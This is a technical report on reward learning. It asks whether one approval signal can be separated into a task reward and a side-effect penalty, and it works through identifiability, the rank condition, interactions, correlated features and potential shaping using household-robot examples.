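# Recovering separate task and side-effect rewards from one feedback signal

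## The question and the terms it needs

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from their reactions to its behaviour. The program represents what it infers as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing it might do. People can react by demonstrating the task, comparing two attempts at it, or approving or disapproving of a single attempt. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this last kind of feedback "critique", and it is often just a yes or no.

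Such a verdict is hard to interpret when the person cares about more than one thing. Suppose a robot has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible, and it pushes the box across a rug on the way. The person in charge answers "no", which could mean "too slow", "you dirtied the rug", or some mixture of the two. This robot is the running example in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), where its model covers the time a push takes but omits the rug. The question is whether a learner that receives only the combined verdict, however many times, can work out how much of it concerned the task and how much concerned the damage.

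### Decision processes

The standard model of such a robot is a Markov decision process, which represents choices made one after another. At each moment the environment is in some state, which describes everything that bears on what can happen next. In the box-pushing problem, a state consists of the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface at that spot. The robot takes an action, such as moving to a neighbouring square, and the environment enters a new state. A transition function gives the probability of each possible new state. The process is called "Markov" because those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier.

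The reward function R supplies a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. (Some authors let the number depend on the resulting state as well, which makes no difference to the argument below.) A trajectory is one run through the environment: a state, an action, the next state, the next action and so on. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

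G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the robot receives a reward of −1 at every step and that γ is 0.9. A three-step route then has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and a six-step route has a return of about −4.69, so the shorter route is better.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either a single action or a fixed probability of choosing each action. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Because the return depends on the reward function R, changing R can change the optimal policy even if the room stays the same. For example, a robot rewarded only for saving time will go straight across the rug, while one that also loses enough reward for dirtying the rug will go around it.

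### Side effects

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. The 2022 paper adds the word "unmodeled" to this definition. From here on, "side effect" means an undesired effect that the agent's model leaves out. An agent can therefore do its task perfectly, by the standard of its model, and still cause harm. The 2020 overview gives the example of a self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles and splashes people on the pavement. Driving fast through a puddle is the best policy if the reward function counts only travel time.

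Better sensors would not solve this problem, because a robot can detect a scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds scratches. Whether an effect is unwelcome, and how unwelcome, depends on the people who live with it. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore formally define the penalty in terms of the trajectory, the environment, and a parameter for the user's tolerance. Two owners of identical rugs can have different penalties, so the robot has to get the penalty from each owner.

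Under this definition, what counts as a side effect depends partly on how the designer writes the assignment. If the designer had included "keep the rug clean", dirt on the rug would be a failure at the task. To separate two parts of a person's judgement, a learner needs a distinction that does not change with the wording of the assignment's code, so it is better to define each part by what it concerns. The task reward, T, is the part of the evaluator's judgement that concerns how well the robot does its assigned task. The side-effect penalty, S, is the part that concerns unwanted effects on the surroundings, and it is usually negative or zero. Some events affect both, such as a spill that ruins the floor and also stops the robot. The 2020 overview describes side effects that block the task as relatively easy to identify. Side effects that do not interfere with the task, such as dirt on the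 rug, are the difficult ones.

### One signal that depends on a sum

The summed reward is T + S. An approval signal is one number, or one yes or no, that the evaluator gives for an action or course of action. We assume throughout that the signal depends on T and S only through their sum. The evaluator might report T + S as a score, or answer "yes" whenever the sum exceeds some threshold, or do either with occasional mistakes. The learner tries to recover T and S separately from the signal.

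Adding the task and side-effect rewards is an idealisation, because it assumes that the evaluator can weigh lost minutes against a stained rug on one scale. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the two may come in different units, such as the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning. Someone who would never forgive a ruined heirloom, however fast the delivery, is not adding in any ordinary way. Still, a person who gives a single verdict on a mixed result has to combine the two somehow, and a sum is the simplest way. A sum also fits the mathematics of returns, since the return of T + S along a trajectory is the return of T plus the return of S.

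T and S are hard to separate when neither is known and people give one answer for both. Two related problems are easier. If the designer has already written down T, as in the box-pushing work, a learner with exact scores can subtract T from the score to get S. If people answer two questions, the learner can fit a separate function to each set of answers. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar 2022 system by Cosner and colleagues, which learned its main reward from comparisons and a second, safety-related reward from yes-or-no judgements of actions.

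### What unlimited feedback can settle

Economists have studied questions of this form, which they call identification problems, for about a century. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a quantity as identified, roughly, if we could work it out from knowing the whole population the data come from. In the textbook case, the data are prices and quantities sold. Each observation is a point where a supply curve crosses a demand curve, so the points need not trace out either curve. Lewbel credits Philip Wright with first recognizing this problem, in 1915. An apparent demand curve for pig iron sloped upwards because it was actually a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. The evaluator's verdict on the robot has the same structure, since it is one observed quantity that depends on two unknown functions.

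A reward, or a pair of rewards, is identifiable if unlimited feedback, free of sampling error, would determine it uniquely. It is partially identifiable if such feedback would narrow it to a set with more than one member. The feasible set contains all the rewards, or pairs of rewards, that fit the feedback equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes "fit equally well" precise by treating a source of feedback as a function f from a reward function to the resulting data. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable from that source exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). The output of f can be a probability distribution over answers, so the definition covers evaluators who make random errors.

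Feasible sets are most familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, where a program watches an expert and infers the reward the expert is pursuing. There, the feasible set consists of every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, describe these rewards as equally plausible candidates for the true reward, and note that there are infinitely many no matter how many demonstrations the expert provides.

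Non-identifiability is a different problem from having too little data, because more data of the same kind does not reduce it. A learner may be badly wrong about the summed reward after ten verdicts and will usually be less wrong after ten thousand, but the non-identifiability remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the reason for expert data: if two rewards lead to the same behaviour, and so to the same distribution of data, no estimation method that uses only those data can tell them apart.

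In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the space of possible rewards remained feasible after different kinds of feedback in a small simulated environment. With five queries, demonstrations left the smallest region, because each one rules out many rewards at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between trajectories left the smallest region. How much a kind of feedback reveals in a few examples is thus a poor guide to how much it can eventually reveal. They also prove that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, and they call such ambiguities "structural rather than data-driven".

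All of these results concern one unknown reward. With two unknown parts there is a further obstacle, and it takes one line to state. The derivation is original here, though it does no more than apply the definition of Skalse and colleagues to a pair. Let h be any function of states and actions whatever. Then

(T + h) + (S − h) = T + S.

The pairs (T, S) and (T + h, S − h) have the same sum for every action in every state, so every trajectory has the same return under both. Any signal that depends only on the sum, whether scores, yes-or-no answers or comparisons, is also the same for both pairs, including any errors. Both pairs are therefore in the feasible set, and no amount of approval data will remove either.

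Different choices of h give very different pairs. Taking h = S gives (T + S, 0), where every complaint is about the task. Taking h = −T gives (0, T + S), where every verdict is about side effects. If h is negative for pushes over the rug and zero elsewhere, some of the displeasure about dirt becomes displeasure about slowness. A room with 100 combinations of state and action has 200 unknowns, a task reward and a side-effect reward for each combination, but an exact score for every combination gives only 100 equations.

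If S is never positive, as is usual for a penalty, then T is at least T + S, so an exact score gives a lower bound on the task reward in each state. It gives no upper bound, because any positive h raises the inferred task reward and makes the inferred penalty more severe by the same amount, which keeps the penalty from being positive.

Adding environments does not by itself separate T from S either. Lazzati and colleagues list proposed remedies for the ambiguity that arises when many rewards explain one expert's behavior, including demonstrations from several environments, demonstrations from several experts, and further kinds of human feedback. These can narrow down the summed reward. But if T and S are the same functions in the new environment and the signal there still depends only on their sum, the shift by h leaves the signal unchanged.

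Any method that recovers T and S must therefore get the missing information from outside the approval signal. It must either assume something about the two parts that rules out most choices of h, or use data that depend on T differently than on S. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, describe the drawbacks of each approach in empirical economics. Stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible to the extent that the assumptions are hard to justify. New data can be very convincing, but collecting them costs money, and sometimes no plausible data would suffice. Kline and Tamer often recommend doing neither and reporting the whole set of values that the evidence allows.

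To separate supply from demand, economists mostly used assumptions called exclusion restrictions. Here, this means assuming that one component does not depend on a given feature, for instance that the task reward does not depend on the surface under the box. Similar assumptions are used in learning a single reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) cites work that assumes the reward depends only on the state and that the environment has certain properties. The true reward remains ambiguous under those assumptions, but this does no harm when moving to new environments, because every reward in the feasible set carries over in the same way as the true one.

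### Why anyone would want the two parts

A robot that will always push the same box across the same room needs only T + S, because the sum already determines the best policy. Two other uses require T and S separately. The first is carrying the penalty over to a new task. An owner who has taught the robot to spare the rug while moving boxes would like it to spare the rug when it fetches the laundry, without also carrying over the time pressure of the box task. The second is giving the two parts different priorities. The method of Saisubramanian and colleagues puts the task first and reduces side effects only within the "slack", a stated limit on how much task performance the user will give up. A user with a priceless rug might want the opposite order, and neither order can be applied when only the sum is known.

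## Two explanations of why a robot on a rug is disapproved of

An exclusion restriction limits how much can move between T and S. Suppose the task reward depends only on the robot's progress, and the penalty only on its contact with the rug. The shift h from the previous section must then be a function of progress alone and also of contact alone, at least over the steps the learner has seen. Whether a non-constant h can meet both conditions depends on which combinations of progress and contact have occurred. The example below is original to this report and needs only school algebra.

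### Two observations and three unknowns

Two numbers describe each step the robot takes. Let p be 1 if the step moves the box closer to its destination, and 0 otherwise. Let c be 1 if the step touches the rug, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator's score for the step is

b + u p + v c.

Here u is the value of progress, v is the value of touching the rug (negative if the evaluator minds), and b is the score for an idle step off the rug.

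The learner has seen only two kinds of step. Progress off the rug, (p, c) = (1, 0), scores +1. A step on the rug without progress, (0, 1), scores −1. So b + u = 1 and b + v = −1, which makes two equations for three unknowns. Solving them in terms of b gives u = 1 − b and v = −1 − b, so the weights (b, 1 − b, −1 − b) fit the data for every value of b. Three of these solutions give the following scores:

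| Explanation | (b, u, v) | Idle, off the rug | Progress, off the rug | Idle, on the rug | Progress, on the rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | (−1, 2, 0) | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Some of each | (0, 1, −1) | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Side effects only | (1, 0, −2) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The weights in the top row describe an evaluator who dislikes wasted steps and does not care about the rug. The weights in the bottom row describe one who cares only about the rug.

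A step that makes progress across the rug has a predicted score of b + (1 − b) + (−1 − b) = −b, so one exact score for such a step determines b, u and v. An idle step off the rug works equally well, because its score is b. If the additive formula is correct, the learner can therefore find out how much the owner minds dirt without dirtying the rug further.

Assumptions about signs narrow the possibilities without a new observation. If touching the rug is never good, then v ≤ 0 and b is at least −1. If progress is never bad, then u ≥ 0 and b is at most 1. Under both assumptions, b must lie between −1 and 1, with the two one-sided explanations at the ends of that range. These assumptions still don't settle whether the robot should push the box across the rug or stand idle off it, because pushing scores u + v = −2b more, which can be anything from −2 to +2.

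A program that fits these data may still return a single answer, because many fitting methods favour small weights. The sum of the squared weights here is b² + (1 − b)² + (1 + b)² = 3b² + 2, which is smallest at b = 0, so a program that minimises it will return u = 1 and v = −1. These weights are equal in size entirely because the method favours small weights, but they could be mistaken for evidence that the evaluator cares equally about progress and the rug.

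### Linking the observations

The same reasoning applies to features with many values. The score is then T(x) + S(z), where x might be the robot's speed and z the surface under it. We can draw a graph with one dot for each value of x and one for each value of z, and a line between two dots if the learner has seen those values together. A connected part of this graph is a set of dots that are all joined by lines, directly or through other dots.

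Suppose the pairs (T, S) and (T′, S′) both fit the same exact scores. Let d(x) = T′(x) − T(x) and e(z) = S(z) − S′(z). For any x and z that occur together, T(x) + S(z) = T′(x) + S′(z), so d(x) = e(z). The difference is therefore the same at both ends of every line, and so throughout each connected part. Conversely, adding a constant to T and subtracting it from S throughout one connected part leaves every observed score unchanged, so exactly one constant per connected part remains free.

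In the rug example, one line joins p = 1 to c = 0 and another joins p = 0 to c = 1. The lines do not meet, so two constants are free, b and how b is split between the task and the penalty. A step with progress on the rug connects all four dots, which determines b but not how it is split.

More scores cannot settle how the baseline is divided between the task reward and the side-effect penalty. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, call this the most salient kind of non-identifiability in additive models. The designer can remove the ambiguity with an anchor, such as assuming that a step on bare floor has zero penalty, which assigns the whole baseline to the task. The choice of anchor makes no difference if the robot works for a fixed number of steps, but it matters if the robot can finish early, because a constant positive reward for every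 step favours long routes and a constant negative reward favours short ones.

Suppose there are three speeds and three surfaces, and the learner has seen four combinations: slow on floorboards (score 2), slow on a mat (1), medium on the mat (2) and fast on the rug (−1). One part of the graph contains slow, medium, floorboards and mat, so the learner can predict a score of 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 for the unseen combination of medium speed on floorboards. The other part contains only fast and rug, so the learner cannot tell whether the low score was for the speed or the surface. One score for fast driving on floorboards would link the two parts and let the learner tell which it was.

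In general, joining m values of x and n values of z into a single part takes at least m + n − 1 observed combinations. Ten speeds and ten surfaces make 100 combinations, but 19 well-chosen ones and one anchor are enough. In the previous section, a room with 100 combinations of state and action had 200 unknowns. Using separate features for the two rewards reduces that to 20.

Labour economists use the same graph to divide wages into a part due to the worker and a part due to the firm. A line joins each worker to every firm where they have worked, so workers who change jobs connect the firms. As He and Robin (2026) explain in *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression*, ordinary least squares needs one normalisation for each connected component, and researchers usually analyse only the largest one. Doing the same for a household robot would mean leaving some of the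 surfaces in the house out of the analysis.

### The rank condition

Many learned rewards are weighted sums of measured features, such as distance travelled or force on a surface. Let Φ be a matrix with one row for each observed step and one column for each task feature. Let Ψ be the corresponding matrix of side-effect features. With weights α and β, the scores are Φα + Ψβ. The learner can separate the two parts over the observed steps exactly when

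rank[Φ Ψ] = rank Φ + rank Ψ.

The rank of a matrix is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, any column that is a weighted sum of the others. [Φ Ψ] is the matrix formed by placing Φ and Ψ side by side.

To see why, suppose that the task features alone can produce some non-zero list of scores w, and that the side-effect features alone can produce it too. Then w can serve as the shift h, so the split is not unique. Conversely, if two different splits give the same totals, the difference between their task parts is such a list, so the split is unique when no such list exists. The lists that both sets of features can produce form a space of dimension rank Φ + rank Ψ − rank[Φ Ψ], which is zero exactly when the condition holds. *Deconstructing Type III* (2017), a paper on the analysis of variance, gives the same condition for any linear model whose columns are divided into two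 groups.

The rug example fails this test with only two kinds of step. If the baseline counts as a task feature, Φ has rank 2, with a column of ones and a column for p, and Ψ has rank 1, with a single column for c. The joined matrix needs rank 3 but has only rank 2. Adding a step in which the robot makes progress while on the rug raises its rank to 3. If both Φ and Ψ had a column of ones, their ranks would add up to 4, and the joined matrix would still fall one short because of the baseline constant. When the data come from an expert who obeys a safety limit, potential shaping and safety costs add further terms to the condition.

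Passing the test gives the learner the values of T and S on the steps it has observed. To find them for new steps, it usually also needs the individual weights, so neither Φ nor Ψ can have redundant columns.

A learner that fails the test may still recover some useful information. In the rug example, the weights (b, u, v) can move only in the direction (1, −1, −1), so raising b lowers u and v by the same amount. The data determine any combination of weights that this movement leaves unchanged, such as u − v, which equals 2 in every explanation. The sum u + v changes, so it remains unknown. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), which applies this theory to a different problem, proves that appending columns never determines a combination of the original weights that was undetermined before. Adding features to the model therefore will not resolve an ambiguous split, but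 adding rows can help if they contain new combinations of features.

### A feature that both parts use

Unlike the features considered so far, speed belongs to both parts, since driving fast delivers the box sooner and also wears out the rug. The score has the form T(progress, speed) + S(speed, surface), and any function of speed can be moved from one part to the other without changing the score. This is true even if the learner has seen every combination of progress, speed and surface.

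Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, show how misleading the parts can then be. Their utility function is u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃), so both terms depend on x₂. In one decomposition, with x₁ held fixed, u₁ is 10 for the first value of x₂ and 5 for the second. Subtracting 5 from u₁ at the first value and adding 5 at the second, with the opposite changes in u₂, turns these numbers into 5 and 10. This reverses the ranking within u₁ without changing the person's preferences over complete outcomes. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) contrasts this with simple additive models, where each attribute has its own term with a clear meaning.

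Braziunas and Boutilier use a construction by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, which selects one decomposition by fixing a default value for each attribute. For the robot, with floorboards and no progress as the defaults, T is the score that the same step would get on floorboards. S is the change in score from replacing the floorboards with another surface at the same speed. This amounts to an anchor at every speed, because it assumes that driving on floorboards has no side-effect penalty however fast the robot goes. If fast driving also scratches the boards or wakes the baby, the task reward will include the owner's annoyance. With three speeds, the designer has to defend three assumptions, whereas the earlier example needed one.

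### Damage that matters more when progress is made

The additive formula can also fail because the two features interact. A robot that pushes a heavy box across the rug grinds dirt into the rug, while a robot idling there leaves only a light mark. Suppose the evaluator scores idling off the rug at 0, progress off the rug at +1, idling on the rug at −1, and progress across the rug at −2. An additive evaluator would score progress across the rug at 1 − 1 = 0. Matching the actual score requires an interaction term of −2, which makes the full formula p − c − 2pc.

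The term −2pc belongs to neither the task part nor the side-effect part. It can mean that progress is worth less on the rug, which concerns the task, or that contact does more harm during a push, which is a side effect. Both explanations give the same scores for all four kinds of step. We can't use the exclusion restriction to choose between them because it rules out both.

Wrongly assuming no interaction can do more harm than leaving the split undetermined. Suppose the learner has no score for an idle step off the rug. It fits the additive formula exactly to the other three scores, since three weights can match any three scores. The result is b = 2, u = −1 and v = −3, so the learner infers that the evaluator dislikes progress.

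All four combinations are necessary for a check. The test quantity is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0),

where f(p, c) is the score. It is zero for additive scores and equals −2 − 1 + 1 + 0 = −2 here. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, proves the general version: when every combination of feature values is possible, a function is a sum of single-feature functions if and only if all such four-corner differences are zero. Decision theory has an equivalent test that uses gambles. Offer the owner an even chance of a push across the rug or an idle step off it, and then an even chance of a push off the rug or an idle step on it. Both gambles give a 50% chance of progress and a 50% chance of contact, so an owner with additive preferences would be indifferent between them.

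Finding an interaction in a learned reward does not prove that the evaluator has one. Di Cecco trained neural networks to predict Californian house prices and added a penalty on four-corner differences. A small penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error by only 0.008, from about 0.370, so most of the interaction in the original network contributed little to the fit. Two learned rewards for a robot could likewise fit the scores about equally well but differ in whether progress makes the damage worse.

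When there is a real interaction, even the value of progress becomes ambiguous. In p − c − 2pc, progress is worth +1 off the rug and −1 on it. If a fraction q of the steps are on the rug and contact is unrelated to progress, its average value is 1 − 2q. That average is +0.5 when a quarter of the steps are on the rug and −0.5 when three quarters are, even though the owner's tastes have not changed. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose a convention that makes the answer unique by attributing as much of the variation as possible to the single-feature terms and calling only the rest interaction. But as they acknowledge, the result depends on the distribution of the data, so a task reward obtained this way would change if the owner bought a bigger rug.

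An interaction interferes less with recovery when its form is known. *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* (2025) studies outcomes of the form a + b + βab, where a is a worker's productivity and b is a firm's. Multiplying the outcome by β and adding 1 gives (1 + βa)(1 + βb), with one factor for the worker and one for the firm. If β is given and isn't zero, a connected graph of workers and firms determines every factor once one of them is fixed. The proof has to exclude factors equal to zero, because the product is then zero whatever the other factor is, and yes-or-no approval has the same problem.

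### When either fault leads to a "no"

An evaluator might reject any action with a task fault, a side-effect fault or both, and approve everything else. This rule still depends only on a sum. If T is −1 for an action with a task fault and 0 otherwise, and S is defined the same way for side-effect faults, the evaluator approves exactly when T + S = 0.

Let A be the set of actions with task faults and B the set with side-effect faults. Even with unlimited answers, the learner can identify only the union of A and B. Approval shows that an action has neither fault, but a rejected action may be in A, B or both. Five rejected actions therefore allow 3⁵ = 243 possible pairs of sets, and the learner has no basis in the data for choosing among them. This count and the argument in the next two paragraphs are original to this report.

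Separate features help only when the learner also has approvals. Assume that task faults depend only on x and side-effect faults only on z. An approved action then has no fault in either its x-value or its z-value. If the same x-value later appears in a rejected action, the fault must lie in that action's z-value. Suppose the evaluator approves progress off the rug and rejects an idle step on it. If the evaluator also approves progress across the rug, touching the rug is harmless and idleness is the fault. If the evaluator rejects progress across the rug, touching the rug is a fault, but idleness may or may not be one too. To find out, the learner needs the evaluator's answer for an idle step off the rug. An exact score for progress across the rug would have determined both weights at once.

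Once the learner has tried every combination of x-value and z-value, a single approval is enough to identify all the faults. The approved x-value isn't faulty, so if the evaluator disapproves of a combination containing it, the z-value must be at fault. The learner can use the approved z-value to test the x-values in the same way. If the evaluator approves nothing, the learner knows only that all the x-values are faulty or all the z-values are.

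Economists have studied a version of this problem with random errors since a 1980 paper by Dale Poirier. Poirier (2014) summarises the model in *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit*. It has two hidden yes-or-no outcomes, and only their product is visible. For the robot, the hidden outcomes are "no task fault" and "no side-effect fault", and the product is approval. *Who presents and where?* (2020) applies the model to research seminars in American economics departments. A talk takes place if the department invites the speaker and the speaker accepts, so a missing talk could mean that the department didn't invite the speaker or that the speaker declined. The study assumes that a speaker's age affects acceptance but not invitations.

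This is an exclusion restriction, which the model needs. *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) says that Poirier's conditions require a variable that appears in only one of the two equations. A note for users of the statistics program Stata, *bivariate probit with partial observability*, warns that the parameters may not be identified if both equations use the same variables. A robot's designer would need something comparable, such as a surface that affects only damage. Even then, the seminar study notes, identification is weaker than if both decisions were visible.

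### Features that nearly always occur together

Exact confounding is rare outside small examples. More often, the informative combinations occur but are uncommon. Suppose that scores contain random errors with variance σ², and that the learner fits b, u and v by least squares to n steps. Let ρ be the correlation between p and c. The variance of the estimated value of progress is

Var(û) = σ² / [n Var(p) (1 − ρ²)],

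and the formula for the rug has Var(c) in place of Var(p). The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of the variation in progress that contact with the rug does not predict, and only this share helps to separate the two. With a correlation of 0.95 the variance is 1/(1 − 0.9025) ≈ 10.3 times what it would be without correlation. Statisticians call this multiple the variance inflation factor. At a correlation of 0.99 it is about 50. The sign of the correlation makes no difference.

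If half of the steps make progress and half touch the rug, a correlation of −0.95 between the two means that 2.5% of steps do both or neither. Out of 1,000 steps, 975 are of the two kinds in the original example, and the other 25 provide almost all the information about how to divide the score. The learner would need about 10,300 such steps to estimate u as precisely as it could from 1,000 steps without correlation. Collecting more data therefore helps here, unlike in the exact case.

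The loss of precision affects only some combinations of weights. In the same room, correlation roughly halves the variance of û − v̂ but makes the variance of û + v̂ 20 times as large. The learner can therefore be very sure how the two familiar kinds of step compare but still very unsure whether to cross the rug.

Graphs with many values have the same weakness when only a few lines join two large groups of dots. In *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, Jochmans and Weidner (2016) examined a network of elementary-school teachers in North Carolina, where the aim is to separate the effect of a teacher from that of the pupils. The network was connected, which met the formal condition for a unique answer, but the connection was weak. In a simple model of these data, the usual formula gave standard errors about 40% smaller on average than the true spread of the estimates, so an analyst could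 have been far too confident in the answer.

He and Robin had a similar difficulty with French wage records. In their ordinary least squares estimates, workers with high individual effects tended to be at firms with low ones. Ridge regression, which penalises large estimates, reversed the sign of this relationship. They consider the ridge result more reasonable, and their simulations support using the method to describe the overall distribution of effects. But ridge regression also produces estimates when the graph is disconnected and the analyst has chosen no normalisation, so a designer who uses it needs to check separately whether the graph is connected.

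Correlation is only the simplest form of dependence. *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017) cites a 1989 result by Buja and colleagues that the components of certain additive models are unique if there is no "concurvity", where a function of one feature matches a combination of functions of the others. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) notes that under exact concurvity, any combination of functions that sums to zero can be added to a solution without changing its fit. Zhang and colleagues illustrate approximate concurvity with simulated data in which the outcome depends directly on three features. Replacing one of these with a different, related feature raised the prediction error only from 0.528 to 0.539, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer the true model.

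Accurate predictions on held-out data don't rule out this confusion, because those data usually contain the same correlations. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. The learned reward predicted 97.6% of test comparisons correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. Nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front, so being close to the mouth was correlated with being further towards the back of the head. The learned reward favoured positions further towards the back of the head, and the robot moved the spoon past the patient's face. The study concerns a single reward, but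 a learner that confuses dirt with delay would also predict held-out data well, for the same reason.

People's reactions often produce such correlations by themselves. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) notes that a single correction changes many features at once. An owner who steers the robot off the rug may also lengthen its route. The paper cites earlier work in which the learner updated only the feature that had changed most, which reduced unintended learning. That rule would attribute the whole correction to either the rug or the route, but the owner may have meant some of each. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that looks for features with too little supervision and asks the person about them. For the robot in the example, the most useful question would be about one of the 25 unusual steps, and only the idle step off the rug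 can be tried without losing anything.

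## What scores, comparisons and demonstrations reveal about the summed reward

In most of the examples so far, the learner had an exact score for each step, but people rarely supply that. They rate a whole delivery, pick the better of two deliveries, or do the job themselves while the robot watches. Any of these can leave part of T + S undetermined before the learner tries to divide it. Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains undetermined for each kind of feedback. Their theorems concern a single reward R, which here stands for T + S, and assume unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

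### When ambiguity matters

A source of feedback sorts all possible rewards into groups of indistinguishable ones, and unlimited data reveal only which group contains the true reward.

Whether this does any harm depends on what the learner wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues treat the use as a function g of the reward, just as they treat the source as a function f. For example, g(R) could be the best policy for R in a particular room. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the source if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

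f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If the learner knows R only up to multiplication by a positive number, it can still plan, because doubling a reward doubles the return of every policy and leaves the best policy unchanged. However, it needs to know the size of the reward to decide whether a delivery is worth the electricity it uses.

Later processing cannot recover information that an earlier step discarded. For example, a program that turns the feedback into a ranking of deliveries and then uses only the ranking cannot distinguish two rewards that give the same ranking.

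### Exact scores for whole runs

Suppose the evaluator reports the exact return of every endless run from the robot's starting state. The learner still cannot work out the reward for each step, because different step rewards can add up to the same totals. The main reason is potential shaping, which Skalse and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add

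F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a run, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Shaping therefore changes all returns from the same starting state by the same amount, which leaves the best policies unchanged. If Φ is zero at the start, the returns don't change. Skalse and colleagues prove that exact scores for whole runs determine the reward up to shaping with Φ zero at the start. The scores also don't determine the rewards of steps that no run can include, such as those inside a room the robot can never enter.

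Shaping can hide an entire side-effect penalty. (This example and the next are original to this report.) Suppose a robot can knock over a potted plant and can also stand it up again. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be −10 while the plant is on the floor and 0 while it is upright. The shaping term is then

- 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 for knocking the plant over,
- 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = +1 for each further step that the plant stays on the floor, and
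- 0 + 10 = +10 for standing it up.

This penalty subtracts reward for damage and returns it on repair, adjusted for the delay. If the robot knocks the plant over on its first step and stands it up on its third, the total is −9 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 0. If the plant stays down forever, the rewards of 1 per step add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which also cancels the initial −9. An owner with this penalty would therefore give every endless run the same score as an owner who didn't care about the plant. The best policy is the same for both owners, so a robot that only has to act well for them can ignore the difference.

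The rewards given while the plant is on the floor are essential. Without them, never picking the plant up would reduce the total reward by 9, and the scores would reflect that reduction.

Assuming that penalties are never positive rules out rewarding a robot for leaving a plant on the floor, which few owners would do, but it doesn't rule out all shaping. Suppose the robot can break a vase and cannot mend it. One owner subtracts 9 from the reward when the vase breaks and nothing afterwards. Another subtracts nothing at that moment but 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second owner's deductions also total 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, discounted to the moment of the break, so both owners give every run the same score. The two penalties differ by a shaping term whose potential is 0 before the vase breaks and −10 afterwards.

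Two changes to the set-up would distinguish these owners. In a run that starts with the vase already broken, the first owner gives no penalty, while the second gives penalties totaling 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Letting the robot finish early also works, because stopping soon after the accident avoids most of the second owner's penalties and none of the first's.

### Comparisons, and why mistakes help

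Comparing two runs is often easier for people than scoring one. The usual model of such comparisons assumes that people make mistakes, and make fewer of them when the difference is large. The probability of preferring the second run is

P = exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)],

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and β measures how reliable the person is. If β is 1, the person picks the better of two runs 73% of the time when their returns differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3.

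The mistakes are what reveals magnitudes. If the learner sees the same comparison often enough, it learns P, and it can then solve for the difference:

G₂ − G₁ = (1/β) ln[P / (1 − P)].

Comparisons of whole runs from the starting state therefore reveal every difference between returns, but not their overall level. In an endless task with γ = 0.9, giving the robot an extra reward of 1 per step adds 10 to every run's return, so no comparison can detect it. Exact scores are slightly more informative because they would reveal the extra 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of whole runs determine the reward up to potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential, again leaving aside steps that no run can include.

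Noisy comparisons between fragments of runs provide even more information. The model allows fragments of any length that start anywhere, including an empty fragment with a return of zero. Comparing a single step with the empty fragment gives the exact reward for that step. For example, if people prefer the step 73% of the time and β is 1, its reward is about 1. This removes the shaping ambiguity, so the learner can determine T + S for every possible step.

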